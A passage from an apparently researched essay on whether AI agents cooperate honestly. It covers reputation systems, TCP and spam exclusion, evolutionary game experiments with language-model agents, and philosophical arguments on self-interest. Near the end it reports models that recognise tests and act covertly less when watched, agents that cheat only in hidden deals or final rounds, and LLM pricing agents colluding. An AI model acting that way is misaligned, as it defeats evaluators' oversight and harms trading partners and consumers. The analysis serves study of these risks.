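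An agent's record also doesn't follow it from one blockchain to another. Among agents registered on more than one, Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between their scores on each. An agent could cheat on one blockchain and still have a clean record on another. Its identity could even change hands, because it is a token that the owner can sell.

It is unclear how many buyers rely on these scores. The study did not examine whether manipulation had cost anybody money, and little was at stake, since the median agent on Base had received 70 cents in payments, though that was still 259 times the cost of manipulating its score. Adoption of the identity registry is also a poor guide to adoption of the ratings. In August 2026, BNB Smart Chain held 62% of the 386,665 identities that Jin and colleagues counted across 26 networks, but only 2% of the ratings.

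Among other changes, Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a payment. A cheat could still pay itself from a second account and get the money back, so a fake rating would cost it little more than a transaction fee. They also propose that reviewers put down a stake, which they lose if a dispute goes against them. This would cost a cheat more, but somebody would have to judge the disputes. *AgentValve* (2026) instead limits what a buyer can lose. Honest agents set how much they will risk on each part of the network, and a cheat can't raise that amount by filling its own part with fake identities. An honest newcomer would presumably face a low limit too.

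### Why most computers slow down for one another

The internet has long depended on senders slowing down when the network is crowded, though no one checks that they will before they connect. This rule is part of the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which carries most web pages and downloads. In 1986, before the rule existed, the rate of useful data between two sites in Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Senders had responded to lost data by sending it again, which made the crowding worse. Jacobson (1988), who describes the collapse in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, designed the remedy. A sender increases the amount it has in transit by one packet per round trip while no packets are lost, and halves that amount when one is.

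Under this arrangement, a sender can get more bandwidth by being greedy. If two users share a crowded link and each has one connection, each gets about half the capacity. If one of them opens four connections and the other keeps one, the first gets about 80%. A sender can also gain by reacting less to losses. By the standard formula for long transfers, a sender that cuts back by an eighth instead of a half gets about 2.2 times as much data through at the same rate of loss. In both cases the packets are well formed, and ordinary routers pass them on like any others.

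Most senders comply anyway, mainly because the rule is built into operating systems. A few groups of engineers write that code, and they know that their own users would suffer if everyone stopped slowing down. Very few people would rewrite part of an operating system to speed up a download. Compliance is therefore closer to developer choice than to exclusion, since a sender that ignores the rule keeps its access.

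The arrangement is less safe when a large sender designs its own rule. Google introduced a method called BBR in 2016 and used it for YouTube. *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control* (Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues, 2019) reports that a single BBR connection could take 40% of a link shared with as many as 16 ordinary ones. An equal share would have been about 6%. Google developed BBR partly because the older methods slow down needlessly on some links, and it tried to make later versions share better. But no network excluded YouTube, and its viewers had little reason to complain.

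If every sender on a network were selfish, the outcome would depend on the protocol they used and how routers handled their traffic. Akella, Seshan and colleagues modelled this in *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (2002). With the TCP of the early 1990s, selfish senders still used the network fairly efficiently, because aggressive senders recovered badly from the losses they caused. Newer versions of TCP recovered better, so senders gained from being aggressive and the overall outcome was much worse. A simple change to how routers drop packets could fix this without tracking every connection.

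As in this case, a few developers set the defaults for most AI agents. Defaults such as limiting requests to a small website or honouring a quoted price could spread in the same way. The resemblance weakens where money is involved. A user can change an agent's prompt with one sentence and may save hundreds of dollars, whereas a download that takes more than its share of bandwidth saves a few seconds. Developers also compete on how much their agents save users, while operating system makers have never had to win customers by crowding out other people's downloads.

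### How large receivers shut out spam

Email is a better test of exclusion, because receivers routinely refuse mail. Email originally let anyone send a message under anyone's name. Engineers later added three checks, which let the owner of a domain such as example.com publish a list of servers allowed to send its mail (SPF), sign each message (DKIM), and tell receivers what to do with mail that fails (DMARC). These checks establish which domain a message came from, so a spammer who registers a domain and sets them up correctly will pass.

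Blocklists exclude senders because of their conduct. Organisations such as Spamhaus list network addresses that have sent spam, and a receiving server looks up each sender before it accepts a message. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues took over part of a network of hijacked computers and redirected the links in its spam to harmless copies of the advertised sites. Receiving servers accepted roughly 24% of about 350 million messages for an online pharmacy, though some of the rest went to dead addresses. Only 28 recipients tried to buy anything. A spammer can lose three-quarters of the messages and carry on, because sending more costs almost nothing.

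Shutting out the senders' hosts had a larger but briefer effect. In November 2008, internet providers cut off McColo, a Californian company whose computers controlled much of the world's spam. Global spam fell by around two-thirds almost immediately. It returned to near its old level within months as spammers found new hosts, much as a banned agent returns under a new name.

In February 2024, Google and Yahoo used their size to impose both format and conduct rules on bulk email senders. Anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail users must now authenticate them and keep the share reported as spam below 0.3%. Google said later that year that unauthenticated messages to Gmail had fallen by 65%. This figure measures compliance with the format rule, and spam may have fallen by less. But authentication lets Gmail trace complaints to a sender, and a sender with too many complaints loses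 access to Gmail's users even if its messages meet the format rule.

The rule spread without a vote among senders, for the reason the two-protocol model suggests. A shop whose customers mostly use Gmail has no other way to reach their Gmail inboxes, so it complies if those customers are worth more than the cost of complying. It then sends authenticated mail to everyone else too.

Small honest senders pay the most in proportion, because much of the cost is the same however much they send. If compliance costs $200 and each recipient reached is worth one cent, a shop with a million recipients more than covers the cost by reaching 3% of them, but a club with 2,000 members can't cover it even by reaching them all. Spammers write to millions, so the cost deters them no more than it deters the shop. Carlos Fenollosa, a software engineer who had run his own mail server for 23 years, gave up in 2022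 and wrote that large providers discarded his messages because of the block of addresses his server was in, whatever he did. Most small senders now pay a large provider to send their mail, which makes those providers even larger.

A similar rule for AI agents would require a gatekeeper that many agents need, perhaps a card network or a big store. The gatekeeper could refuse agents that drew more than a set number of upheld complaints per thousand orders. Amazon is big enough to do this, though so far it has acted against agents that lack its permission rather than agents that cheat.

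Detection would be harder than in email, where a person can recognise spam at a glance and report it with one click. The gatekeeper also has to serve the people who are harmed. Spam annoys Gmail's own users, so Google gains by blocking it. A shopping agent's false refund claims hurt merchants rather than the agent's users, so a complaints limit is more likely to come from a card network that merchants pay than from the company that runs the agent.

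## Experiments that select among populations of language-model agents

If a card network set a complaints limit for agents, it could take years to learn whether honest agents spread as a result. Researchers can get a rougher answer much sooner by building a small population of language-model agents, having them play a game that rewards defection, and copying the agents that earn the most.

### The donor game

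Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used the donor game. Each run had twelve agents, all on the same model, and each agent started with 10 units. In each of twelve rounds, the agents met in pairs. One agent in each pair, the donor, could give away any number of its units, and the other received twice that number. The agents swapped roles each round. The average agent would finish with 30,720 units if everyone always gave everything, and with 10 if nobody gave anything.

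An agent that gives less keeps more, so generous agents can come out ahead only if donors reward them. The researchers paired agents so that a recipient could not repay its donor directly. But each donor saw what share the recipient had given away in the previous round, what share the agent it gave to had given in the round before that, and so on for up to three rounds. Donors could therefore give less to agents that had been stingy with others, which is a mild form of exclusion.

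After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote their own strategies. The game then restarted, and the process ran for ten generations in all. The agents knew that the richest half would survive.

Vallinder and Hughes ran this five times with each of three models, all now long out of date. Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose only weakly with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell in every run with GPT-4o. Cooperation grew in only three of the five Claude runs. In those three, the first generation gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its units, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population below some threshold of initial cooperation is bound to end in defection. That would fit the exclusion condition, under which cooperators spread only once they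 are common enough, but five runs are few and the gap between 47% and 50% is narrow.

In another version, donors could also spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's units. This option made the Claude populations richer and the Gemini populations poorer. The effect depended on how readily the agents punished, which Gemini agents did in 14% of encounters and Claude agents in 0.06%.

### When biased rewriting looks like selection

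The newcomers in the donor game did not copy the survivors' strategies exactly. If Claude tends to write a more generous strategy than the ones it has just read, giving will rise from one generation to the next even if generous agents are no more likely to survive.

The Price equation can separate the two effects. The version that applied to exact copies had one term, and inexact copying adds another:

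Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

z is the share an agent gives away, w is again its number of copies, and Δz is the average difference in z between those copies and the agent. E is the average over all agents.

Suppose agents give away 50% on average, but the survivors give 49% and the agents that drop out give 51%. Selection alone would lower the average by 1 point. If each newcomer then writes a strategy 4 points more generous than that of the survivor it learned from, the average rises by 2 points, because newcomers are half of the population. Average giving ends at 51%, even though selection favoured the less generous agents.

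Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors, and new GPT-4o agents less so. There was also some sign of selection, though the effect looked weak. In the best Claude run, survivors tended to be the more generous agents in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run.

Removing agents at random, as Pilgrim and colleagues did in their control, would show how much of the change comes from rewriting. In the donor game, the researchers would have to keep six agents at random and still present their strategies as the advice of the best performers, because that description may affect what newcomers write.

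### Aggressive and cooperative versions of the same model

Another way to avoid the problem is to fix the strategies before selection starts. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, then turned them into computer programs. For each of three prompting styles, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academic scientists, so the researchers replaced the scientists with commercial engineers.

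In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models from three companies. Each of twelve agents played 1,000 rounds against every other agent, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The simulation then copied one agent, chosen with probability proportional to its total payoff, and replaced a randomly chosen agent with the copy. It repeated this procedure, which biologists call a Moran process, until all twelve agents had the same attitude. A copy inherited only its parent's attitude and drew a random strategy with that attitude for each match, so no rewriting could bias the result.

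The aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents in each population all came from the same model. The experiment therefore compares how each model's populations evolve, but does not test how the models would fare against one another.

Each figure below is the percentage of 500 runs that ended with only aggressive agents. The named models used the plainest of the three prompts. "With errors" means that each agent had a 10% chance in every round of making the opposite of its chosen move.

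| | 4 of 12 start aggressive | Same, with errors | 8 of 12 start aggressive | Same, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **If payoffs made no difference** | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| **Range over all models and prompts** | 2–27 | 14–40 | 12–65 | 52–77 |

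Without errors, aggressive agents did worse than chance in every case, even when they started as the majority. With GPT-5.4 Mini, for example, this was because two cooperative agents earned 3 each per round when matched with each other, while a cooperative and an aggressive agent earned only about 1.1 each, since the cooperative one soon retaliated. In a population of eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents, a cooperative agent averaged 1.58 per round over its eleven matches and an aggressive one 1.04. Each cooperative agent was therefore about one and a half times as likely as an aggressive one to be a parent.

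Rare cooperators die out in the exclusion model because they earn nothing from the defectors they refuse. In this experiment, they lose almost nothing to a defector, since one bad round in 1,000 barely matters, and they gain a lot when they meet each other. The result depends on these long matches and on agents making the moves they intend. With errors, at least one of the two players makes an unintended move in 19% of rounds, so an agent that retaliates against every defection will often punish an accident. Under these conditions, aggressive agents did better than chance in three of the twelve combinations of model and prompt where they started as the majority.

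One prompting style had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy. When aggressive agents started in the majority, this raised the share of runs they won from 12% to 59% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the rewritten aggressive strategies were much less aggressive. They earned 2.43 per round against each other, up from 1.00, and cooperated only 16 percentage points less often than the cooperative ones. A population taken over by "aggressive" agents may therefore still cooperate most of the time.

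Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that a model's provider predicts the outcome better than the model's generation does. However, the two Google models differed a good deal from each other. Each company's model also turned its own strategies into code, so the differences may partly reflect programming skill. The ranking also doesn't match the one from the donor game. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models here, but OpenAI's model came last in the donor game.

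### Larger groups

Retaliation works well in pairs because it hurts only the defector. In a group that shares a common fund, an agent that stops contributing to punish one free rider also hurts everyone else. This may help explain why Willis and colleagues got much worse results in 2026, when they had hundreds of agents play three group games and let users copy peers with higher payoffs. Larger groups ended up with mostly selfish agents and low welfare in all three games. With groups of four, selection between whole groups partly restored cooperation in two of the games.

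Agents in a group can avoid harming bystanders by punishing only the individuals who defect. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, simulated eight agents who met in a café or pub and split the bill equally, so each was tempted to order the expensive meal. Agents could accept a small loss to impose a larger one on anyone who did, and then copied the strategies of agents with higher payoffs. The researchers report that punishment strengthened cooperation. But none of the four available strategies was to defect unconditionally. The least cooperative agents defected until someone punished them and then cooperated permanently, so the experiment can't show whether punishment would stop persistent defectors.

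### Four institutions compared

Experiments so far have changed one game at a time. *CoopEval*, which Tewolde and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, kept the models and games fixed and changed the institution around them. All the agents had instructions to maximise their own points.

Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the main tests used three games:

- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from 2 to 5. Both get the lower price, but the player who named it also takes 2 from the other. If both name 5, each gets 5, but a player who names 4 instead gets 6. The same reasoning applies at 4 and at 3, so rational players end up at 2.
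- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. Sharing gives them 10 each. Keeping everything gives the second player 20 and the investor nothing, so a cautious investor stays out and both get 4.
- In the public goods game, each of three players has 1 unit to keep or contribute. Every contribution pays 0.5 to each player, so all three get 1.5 if everyone contributes, but each does better by keeping the unit.

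In the repeated games, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw the last three rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so continued cooperation yields an average total of 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 in that round, but if both defect from then on, the average total is only 3 + 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 7.

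In the reputation setting, agents got a new partner at random each round. In one version, they saw the partner's recent games, and in the other, they also saw the recent games of the partner's earlier partners. Agents could not refuse to play, so they could punish a defector only by defecting.

With mediation, agents could delegate their decision to a program whose rules everyone knew. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good rule is for the program to cooperate if both agents delegate and defect if only one does. An agent never does worse by delegating to this program than by defecting itself.

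Contracts required players to pay each other depending on their actions. If a defector has to pay a cooperating partner more than 1, cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. The agents proposed and voted on the terms of both mediation and contracts.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under each institution, though institutions that depend on further rounds need those rounds to be likely enough. But universal defection remains an equilibrium, so the proof does not show what language models will do. The table gives average payoffs over the four games, scaled so that agents earn 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. The second column gives this average after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics.

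| | Equal shares of all six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **No institution** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, with earlier partners' records** | 0.23 | not calculated |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 0.32 | not calculated |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reputation, the closest of these institutions to market exclusion, achieved less than a third of the possible gains from cooperation. In their written reasoning, the agents mentioned uncertainty about the other side's intentions in 58% of decisions, far more than under the other institutions. They also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, which gives an agent little reason to build a good record. Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediation spell out what an agent stands to gain,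 whereas agents have to interpret a history. The agents also had no way to agree on what counted as a good record. He cautions that *CoopEval* compares particular versions of these institutions, so a better reputation system might achieve much more.

Contracts did well partly because the experiment enforced them perfectly and for free. The evidence for mediation is more consistent, because mediation also ranked first in Ng and Shen's barter market, where contracts did slightly worse than having no institution.

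### How the mix of models changed

Without an institution, selection removed GPT-4o, which still cooperated about half the time in three of the games. Adding an institution led selection to remove models that used it badly. For example, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator even when that was in their interest. In the final population under mediation, GPT-4o would have earned 0.25, while the best model earned 1.00. Part of the rise in cooperation therefore came from losing incompetent agents rather than dishonest ones. A real market might drop an honest but incompetent agent for the same reason.

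A high initial payoff did not guarantee survival. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff at the start and the second-lowest at the end, because the models it was playing against had changed. Similarly, a user who picks an agent from last year's results could end up with one that does poorly against current agents.

Tewolde and colleagues could not run this calculation for reputation. The calculation requires a payoff for each combination of models, but agents in the reputation games kept changing partners, so their payoffs did not belong to any one combination. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether selection would have strengthened or destroyed cooperation under reputation.

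### Agents that cooperate out of habit

If agents contribute whatever the circumstances, a good result in one game is weak evidence of what they will do in the next. *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, an October 2026 study, tests for this by varying the stakes. Six players hold 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. An equal split of the target is 20 units each, and reaching it is best for the group only if p is above one half.

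The researchers ran 3,950 games with five models. When all six players were copies of one model, four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every level of risk above zero. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, human groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 0.9 and in none when it was 0.1.

At zero risk, contributing only reduces a model's payoff. The table shows how much each model contributed anyway, how much it contributed when the wording was neutral and it was told that only its own payoff mattered, and how well its groups did across all levels of risk.

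| | Units contributed at zero risk | Same, told that only own payoff matters | Games that reached the target | Share of best possible payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% | 26% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% | 21% |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% | 25% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% | 57% |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% | 80% |

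Gemini and Grok reached the target every time, but Grok wasted most of its money by paying into a fund that was already full. Qwen contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and then usually nothing in the last, so its groups nearly always fell just short of the target.

When the prompt stated the goal, three models wasted less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then adjusted its contribution to the risk, giving 8 units when the risk (p) was 0.1 and 20 when it was 0.9. When the researchers asked them separately, Claude, Gemini and Luna could mostly say which choice paid more at a given risk, but under the original prompt they contributed the same amount whatever the risk.

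The researchers then mixed the models and calculated which would spread if agents copied those that earned more. In a population of six, all playing in the same group, selection favoured Qwen. For example, if five Gemini agents contribute 20 units each and one Qwen agent contributes 18, the group misses the target by 2 units. If p is 0.9, each Gemini agent can then expect to keep 2 units and the Qwen agent 2.2. Qwen would have kept almost 18 more units by contributing the missing 2, but it still does better than the others, so they copy it. When models were weighted by how selection favoured them, groups reached the target in 47% of games at this risk, compared with 76% when every model was equally common.

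In a population of 30 that formed tables at random, Gemini won at moderate and high risk. Agents at a table that met the target kept 20 units each, which left them far better off than a Qwen agent at a table that failed. The switch happened with only seven or eight agents. So a user who judges an agent only by whether it beat the other side will favour a different one from a user who compares its earnings with those of agents across the market.

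The finding is fragile, though. The winner changed when selection was weak or when the researchers left out one of the models. The selection results also come from the original prompt, which did not state the agents' goal. Since stating the goal changed several models' contributions, it could also change which model wins.

### What selection acted on

These experiments differ so much in design that their results can't simply be added up.

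| | What passed to the next generation | What counted as success | What the agents knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vallinder and Hughes** | Advice, which newcomers rewrote | Units at the end of the game | The rules, and that the richest half would survive |
| **Zúñiga Bolívar** | An attitude | Total payoff against all other agents | The game's rules, when they wrote their strategies |
| **Tewolde and colleagues** | The choice of model | Points | The game and institution, and a goal of maximising points |
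| ***Cooperation Without Adaptation*** | The choice of model | Expected units kept | The game's rules, but usually no goal |

The donor-game agents knew how selection worked, so they could plan for it. Giving may have risen because Claude reasoned that generosity would help it survive, regardless of which agents actually survived. Pilgrim and colleagues ruled this out by not telling their agents how the market paid.

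The strength of selection also varied. In the donor game, the seventh-richest agent dropped out even if it was only one unit behind the sixth. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, an agent that earned 4 units less than another (a tenth of the most it could keep) copied it with a probability of 98%. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, the probability of copying was only 52% for a gap of a tenth. Real users probably switch agents less readily than the stronger setting assumes, because they seldom see what other people's agents earn.

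### Which mechanisms the experiments test

Of the three pressures, market exclusion gets the most attention in these experiments, but only in weak forms. Donors could give less to agents with a bad record, and players in repeated games could retaliate. No agent could turn down a partner and look for another, the option that made refusal useful in Ng and Shen's market.

Developer choice is almost absent from these experiments. Vallinder and Hughes say that the break between generations could represent providers changing the prompts or models of agents that underperform. But the agents that underperform in their game are the poor ones, whereas a developer that withdraws a rich agent for cheating removes a successful one. Willis and colleagues leave to future work whether developers could change the outcome by training models to favour the common good or giving them cooperative default instructions.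 Ye and Steinhardt's simulated platforms expelled rule-breakers but did not copy successful agents.

Adding withdrawal to these simulations would be easy. If defectors leave 1.5 times as many copies as cooperators, a developer would have to withdraw at least a third of the defecting copies in each generation to stop defectors from increasing their share of the population. Researchers could then vary how many defectors the developer detects and how much business it loses by withdrawing them.

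None of these experiments lets agents choose between protocols. The mediators and contracts in *CoopEval* resemble services that a protocol might offer, and a mediator that cooperates only when both sides delegate is more useful if others use it. But every agent had access to the same institution, in games of two or three players. To test network effects, researchers would have to let users move between a strict platform and a permissive one, where the value of each depends on how many others have joined.

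## Cooperative behaviour without ethical motives

The experiments score agents on their behaviour, so an agent that keeps a bargain out of honesty earns the same as one that keeps it for fear of losing trade. If this were true everywhere, trading partners would have no reason to care which kind they were dealing with. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether self-interest alone can make people keep their agreements, and much of that argument applies to AI agents.

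### Hobbes, Kant and Gauthier

In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature* in *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes responds to a character he calls the fool, who claims that it is reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so is advantageous. Hobbes answers that nobody can survive without allies. People who think it reasonable to cheat those who help them can join or stay in a society only if its other members misjudge them, and nobody can safely count on that. This resembles market exclusion, but the penalty is harsher because anyone the others throw out "perisheth".

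Hobbes assumes that a person who breaks an agreement shows others what he thinks of agreements, but this is true only if someone notices the breach. Hobbes also didn't rely on exclusion alone. In the same chapter he writes that agreements based on mutual trust are invalid while either side fears that the other won't perform, and that this fear goes away only when there is a power able to punish them.

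Immanuel Kant also relied on institutions. In the *First Supplement* to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he claims that even "a race of devils" could organise a state if they were intelligent. Each devil wants laws for its own protection but secretly wants to exempt itself from them. A good constitution sets the devils' wishes against each other, so that they behave in public as if they did not want to be exempt. Kant accepts that this makes someone a good citizen without making them a good person. He similarly expected trade to lead states to keep the peace without a moral motive.

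Kant argued that even a nation of devils could maintain a state if its constitution set their selfish interests against one another. However, self-interested agents would also have to enforce the rules. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulated markets, bad agents used the reporting system to get rid of competitors. Kant might call this a fault in the constitution, but designers of agent markets would have to find many such faults before the agents did.

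In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that self-interested agents would do better to stop calculating their own advantage at every step. A "straightforward maximiser" always takes the action that benefits it most, whereas a "constrained maximiser" keeps a fair agreement with anyone it expects to do the same, even when cheating would benefit it more. McClennen (1988) explains in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* that constrained maximisers gain because others offer them deals but exclude straightforward maximisers. According to the review *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, Gauthier concluded that moral constraints follow from rational self-interest alone.

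The argument is simplest if agents can read each other's dispositions perfectly. In the file-swapping game, constrained maximisers then earn 3 from each other and 1 from everyone else, while straightforward maximisers earn only 1. Gauthier acknowledged that people are harder to read than this. Suppose two constrained maximisers recognise each other with probability a, and otherwise both defect. With probability e, a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind and gets cheated. If constrained maximisers are a share x of the population, they earn more when

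a / e > 1 + 1/x

Cooperative agents have to recognise each other more than three times as often as they get fooled if they make up half the population, and more than eleven times as often if they make up a tenth. This is a version of the exclusion condition in which agents keep their starting unit when a deal falls through.

Critics asked why a rational agent would honour an agreement once its partner had delivered, since it would then gain more by cheating. This objection applies less to software, because a program can carry out a rule that someone fixed beforehand. In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson (1992) built "moral robots" on this principle, and they beat amoral competitors in a tournament of games that included the prisoner's dilemma. Danielson also had agents communicate, test each other's principles and copy them.

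However, the most successful constraint may still permit exploitation. Suppose a program cooperates only with partners whose own cooperation depends on getting cooperation back. It receives a payoff of 3 with a copy of itself, but 5 when it exploits an agent that cooperates with everyone. It can therefore outcompete a more tolerant program that would cooperate with that agent.

### A conscience that is hard to fake

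The economist Robert Frank agreed that honesty can pay, but thought it pays because honest people really have a conscience and others can see it. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* (Koliofotis, 2021) describes his model, in which people pair up for a joint venture with the payoffs of a single prisoner's dilemma. Honest people don't cheat their partner even when nobody could punish them for it, while dishonest people always cheat. Emotions show in people's faces, posture and breathing, which helps honest people find each other. Someone who had merely calculated that honesty was good for business would not have these emotions or show the signs of them.

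One objection to Frank's model is that cheats could learn to fake a sign of honesty, such as blushing. The model includes only honest people with the honest sign and dishonest people with the dishonest sign. A third type that cheats but has the honest sign would drive out the honest people. Biologists call this the green-beard problem. A gene that gave its bearers a green beard and made them help others with green beards could spread, but a mutant that kept the beard and stopped helping would do better still. Koliofotis replies that a social emotion causes both the helpful behaviour and the visible sign, so a person can't suppress the behaviour without also changing the sign.

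Some evidence suggests that people cannot read such signs. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* tested Frank's idea and reached the conclusion stated in its title. *Evolution of indirect reciprocity under emotion expression* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which faking regret requires no sacrifice and everyone takes expressions of regret into account. Most individuals in the model learn to defect and then look sorry, which reduces cooperation.

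A language model can easily produce an apology, which may have no connection with what it does in the next deal. A constraint that others can check, like the visible "moral AI" in Ao and Wu's model, would be the closest software equivalent of a blush. Developers could also look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity. Koliofotis's reply would apply here if the same internal state caused both the dishonest behaviour and the sign, but repeated retraining could remove the sign without changing the behaviour.

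### Where the two kinds of agent differ

An agent that cares only about its own payoff gains 2 by cheating in the file-swapping game. It will still keep the bargain if

q × s × V > 2

where q is the chance that others find out, s is the chance that the agent will still be trading afterwards, and V is the value of the trade they would then refuse it. Suppose it expects ten more deals worth 3 each, so V is 30. If q is 0.5 and s is 0.9, the expected loss from cheating is 13.5, and the agent behaves well. An honest agent would do exactly the same. McClennen makes a similar point about Gauthier's two types, which choose the same action wherever cooperating is the best way to get others to cooperate.

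The two kinds of agent behave differently once q, s or V is small enough. This can happen when actions are hidden. If an agent sells market reports and buyers have only a 5% chance of discovering invented figures, the expected loss from cheating falls to 1.35 and cheating becomes profitable.

If some deals stay hidden, selection on observed conduct favours agents that cheat only in those deals over honest agents. Suppose 1% of deals are hidden and these cheats earn an average of 0.02 more per deal than honest agents, whatever the mix of the population. Under replicator dynamics, they would grow from 1% of the population to half in about 230 units of time. If every deal were hidden, this would take only 2.3 units. Better monitoring therefore greatly slows the spread of cheats, but does not stop it while some deals remain hidden.

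A known last round has a similar effect, because s is then zero. McClennen notes that a constrained maximiser will cooperate in the last round with a partner it expects to do the same, while a straightforward maximiser won't. Over ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates, an agent that cheats only in the tenth earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, compared with 30 for an honest agent. Both behave identically in the first nine rounds, so if a fifth of all agents would cheat at the end, a fifth of those with nine good rounds would too. An AI agent could be in this position whenever its user is about to close an account or replace the agent.

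The remaining case is an agent that hardly needs partners. If it could earn 2.9 per round by working alone instead of 3 by trading, losing ten deals would reduce its earnings by only 1. It would gain by cheating even if everyone was certain to find out. The fool's best example was also of this kind, a prize large enough to let a man ignore other people's power. Hobbes replied that nobody can reasonably expect to win such a prize, and that anyone who won one would teach others to take it from him in the same way. His reply depends on the odds of winning, which improve as the agent gets stronger. Hendrycks's worry about AI systems too capable to need people is a version of the same problem.

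Hobbes thought a person could behave well without having good character. Someone who refrains from injustice out of fear does nothing wrong, but Hobbes still calls him unrighteous because he acts for "the apparent benefit" and not for justice.

### Models that recognise tests

Developers would like to know which kind of agent they have before they release it. They can put it in a situation where cheating seems safe, but this works only if the agent doesn't realise it is being tested.

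In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported on an attempt to train models not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from their users. Covert behaviour became much rarer, but the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, covert behaviour became rarer if the model thought it was in a test and more common if it didn't. At least part of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests. Newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra still show signs of recognising tests.

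A small improvement in an agent's ability to recognise tests can make it look much more honest. Suppose an agent cheats in 10% of the deals it takes to be real and never in a deal it recognises as a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see it cheat in 1% of them. If an otherwise identical successor recognises 99%, they will see it cheat in 0.1%. The measured rate of cheating would fall by a factor of ten, but the successor would treat its real trading partners no better.

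Researchers can learn more by changing one event in a running market and watching the response. Tran and Yu (2026) did this in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* with small language models they had trained to set prices, some against a rival that copied the model's last price and others against a rival that undercut it. When agents from either group played against copies of themselves, they could earn about 96% of the extra profit a cartel would make, so their profits did not indicate how they would treat a rival that cheated.

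Tran and Yu then duplicated the market and forced one agent in the duplicate to cut its price for a single period. Agents trained against the copying rival ignored the cut. In the run that Tran and Yu show in detail, an agent trained against the undercutting rival matched it in full. But only four of the nine training runs against that rival produced agents that made a 10% cut unprofitable. The agents' writing was also a poor guide to their behaviour, since most of the untrained models that wrote about price wars never started one.

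To test honesty in a similar way, researchers could duplicate a market, remove the signs of monitoring from one copy and compare what the agents do in each. Nobody can run this experiment on a human trader, so in this respect AI agents are easier to assess than people. But the result would be misleading if an agent could tell it was in the duplicate.

### Cooperation at other people's expense

An agent could be completely reliable towards its partners and still do harm, as colluding pricing agents do. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises experiments by Fish and colleagues in which language-model sellers set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. When the researchers inserted concerns about price wars into the agents' plans, prices rose further.

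Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, let the sellers' instructions change with experience. Two agents running on GPT-5.2 each sold one product. They could see each other's prices but not each other's costs, sales or profits, and they could not exchange messages. After they had traded for 30 periods in each of four simulated markets, another language model read the records and rewrote the sellers' shared instructions to raise profit. Tian barred this model from mentioning specific prices or using the instructions to pass secret messages.

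By the third rewrite, the instructions recommended keeping a steady discount relative to the rival, avoiding equal prices and raising prices when the rival did. Prices became more stable, and each seller's profit moved closer to its share of monopoly profit (p = 0.03 for the change from the original instructions to the third rewrite). The sellers behaved similarly in four new markets.

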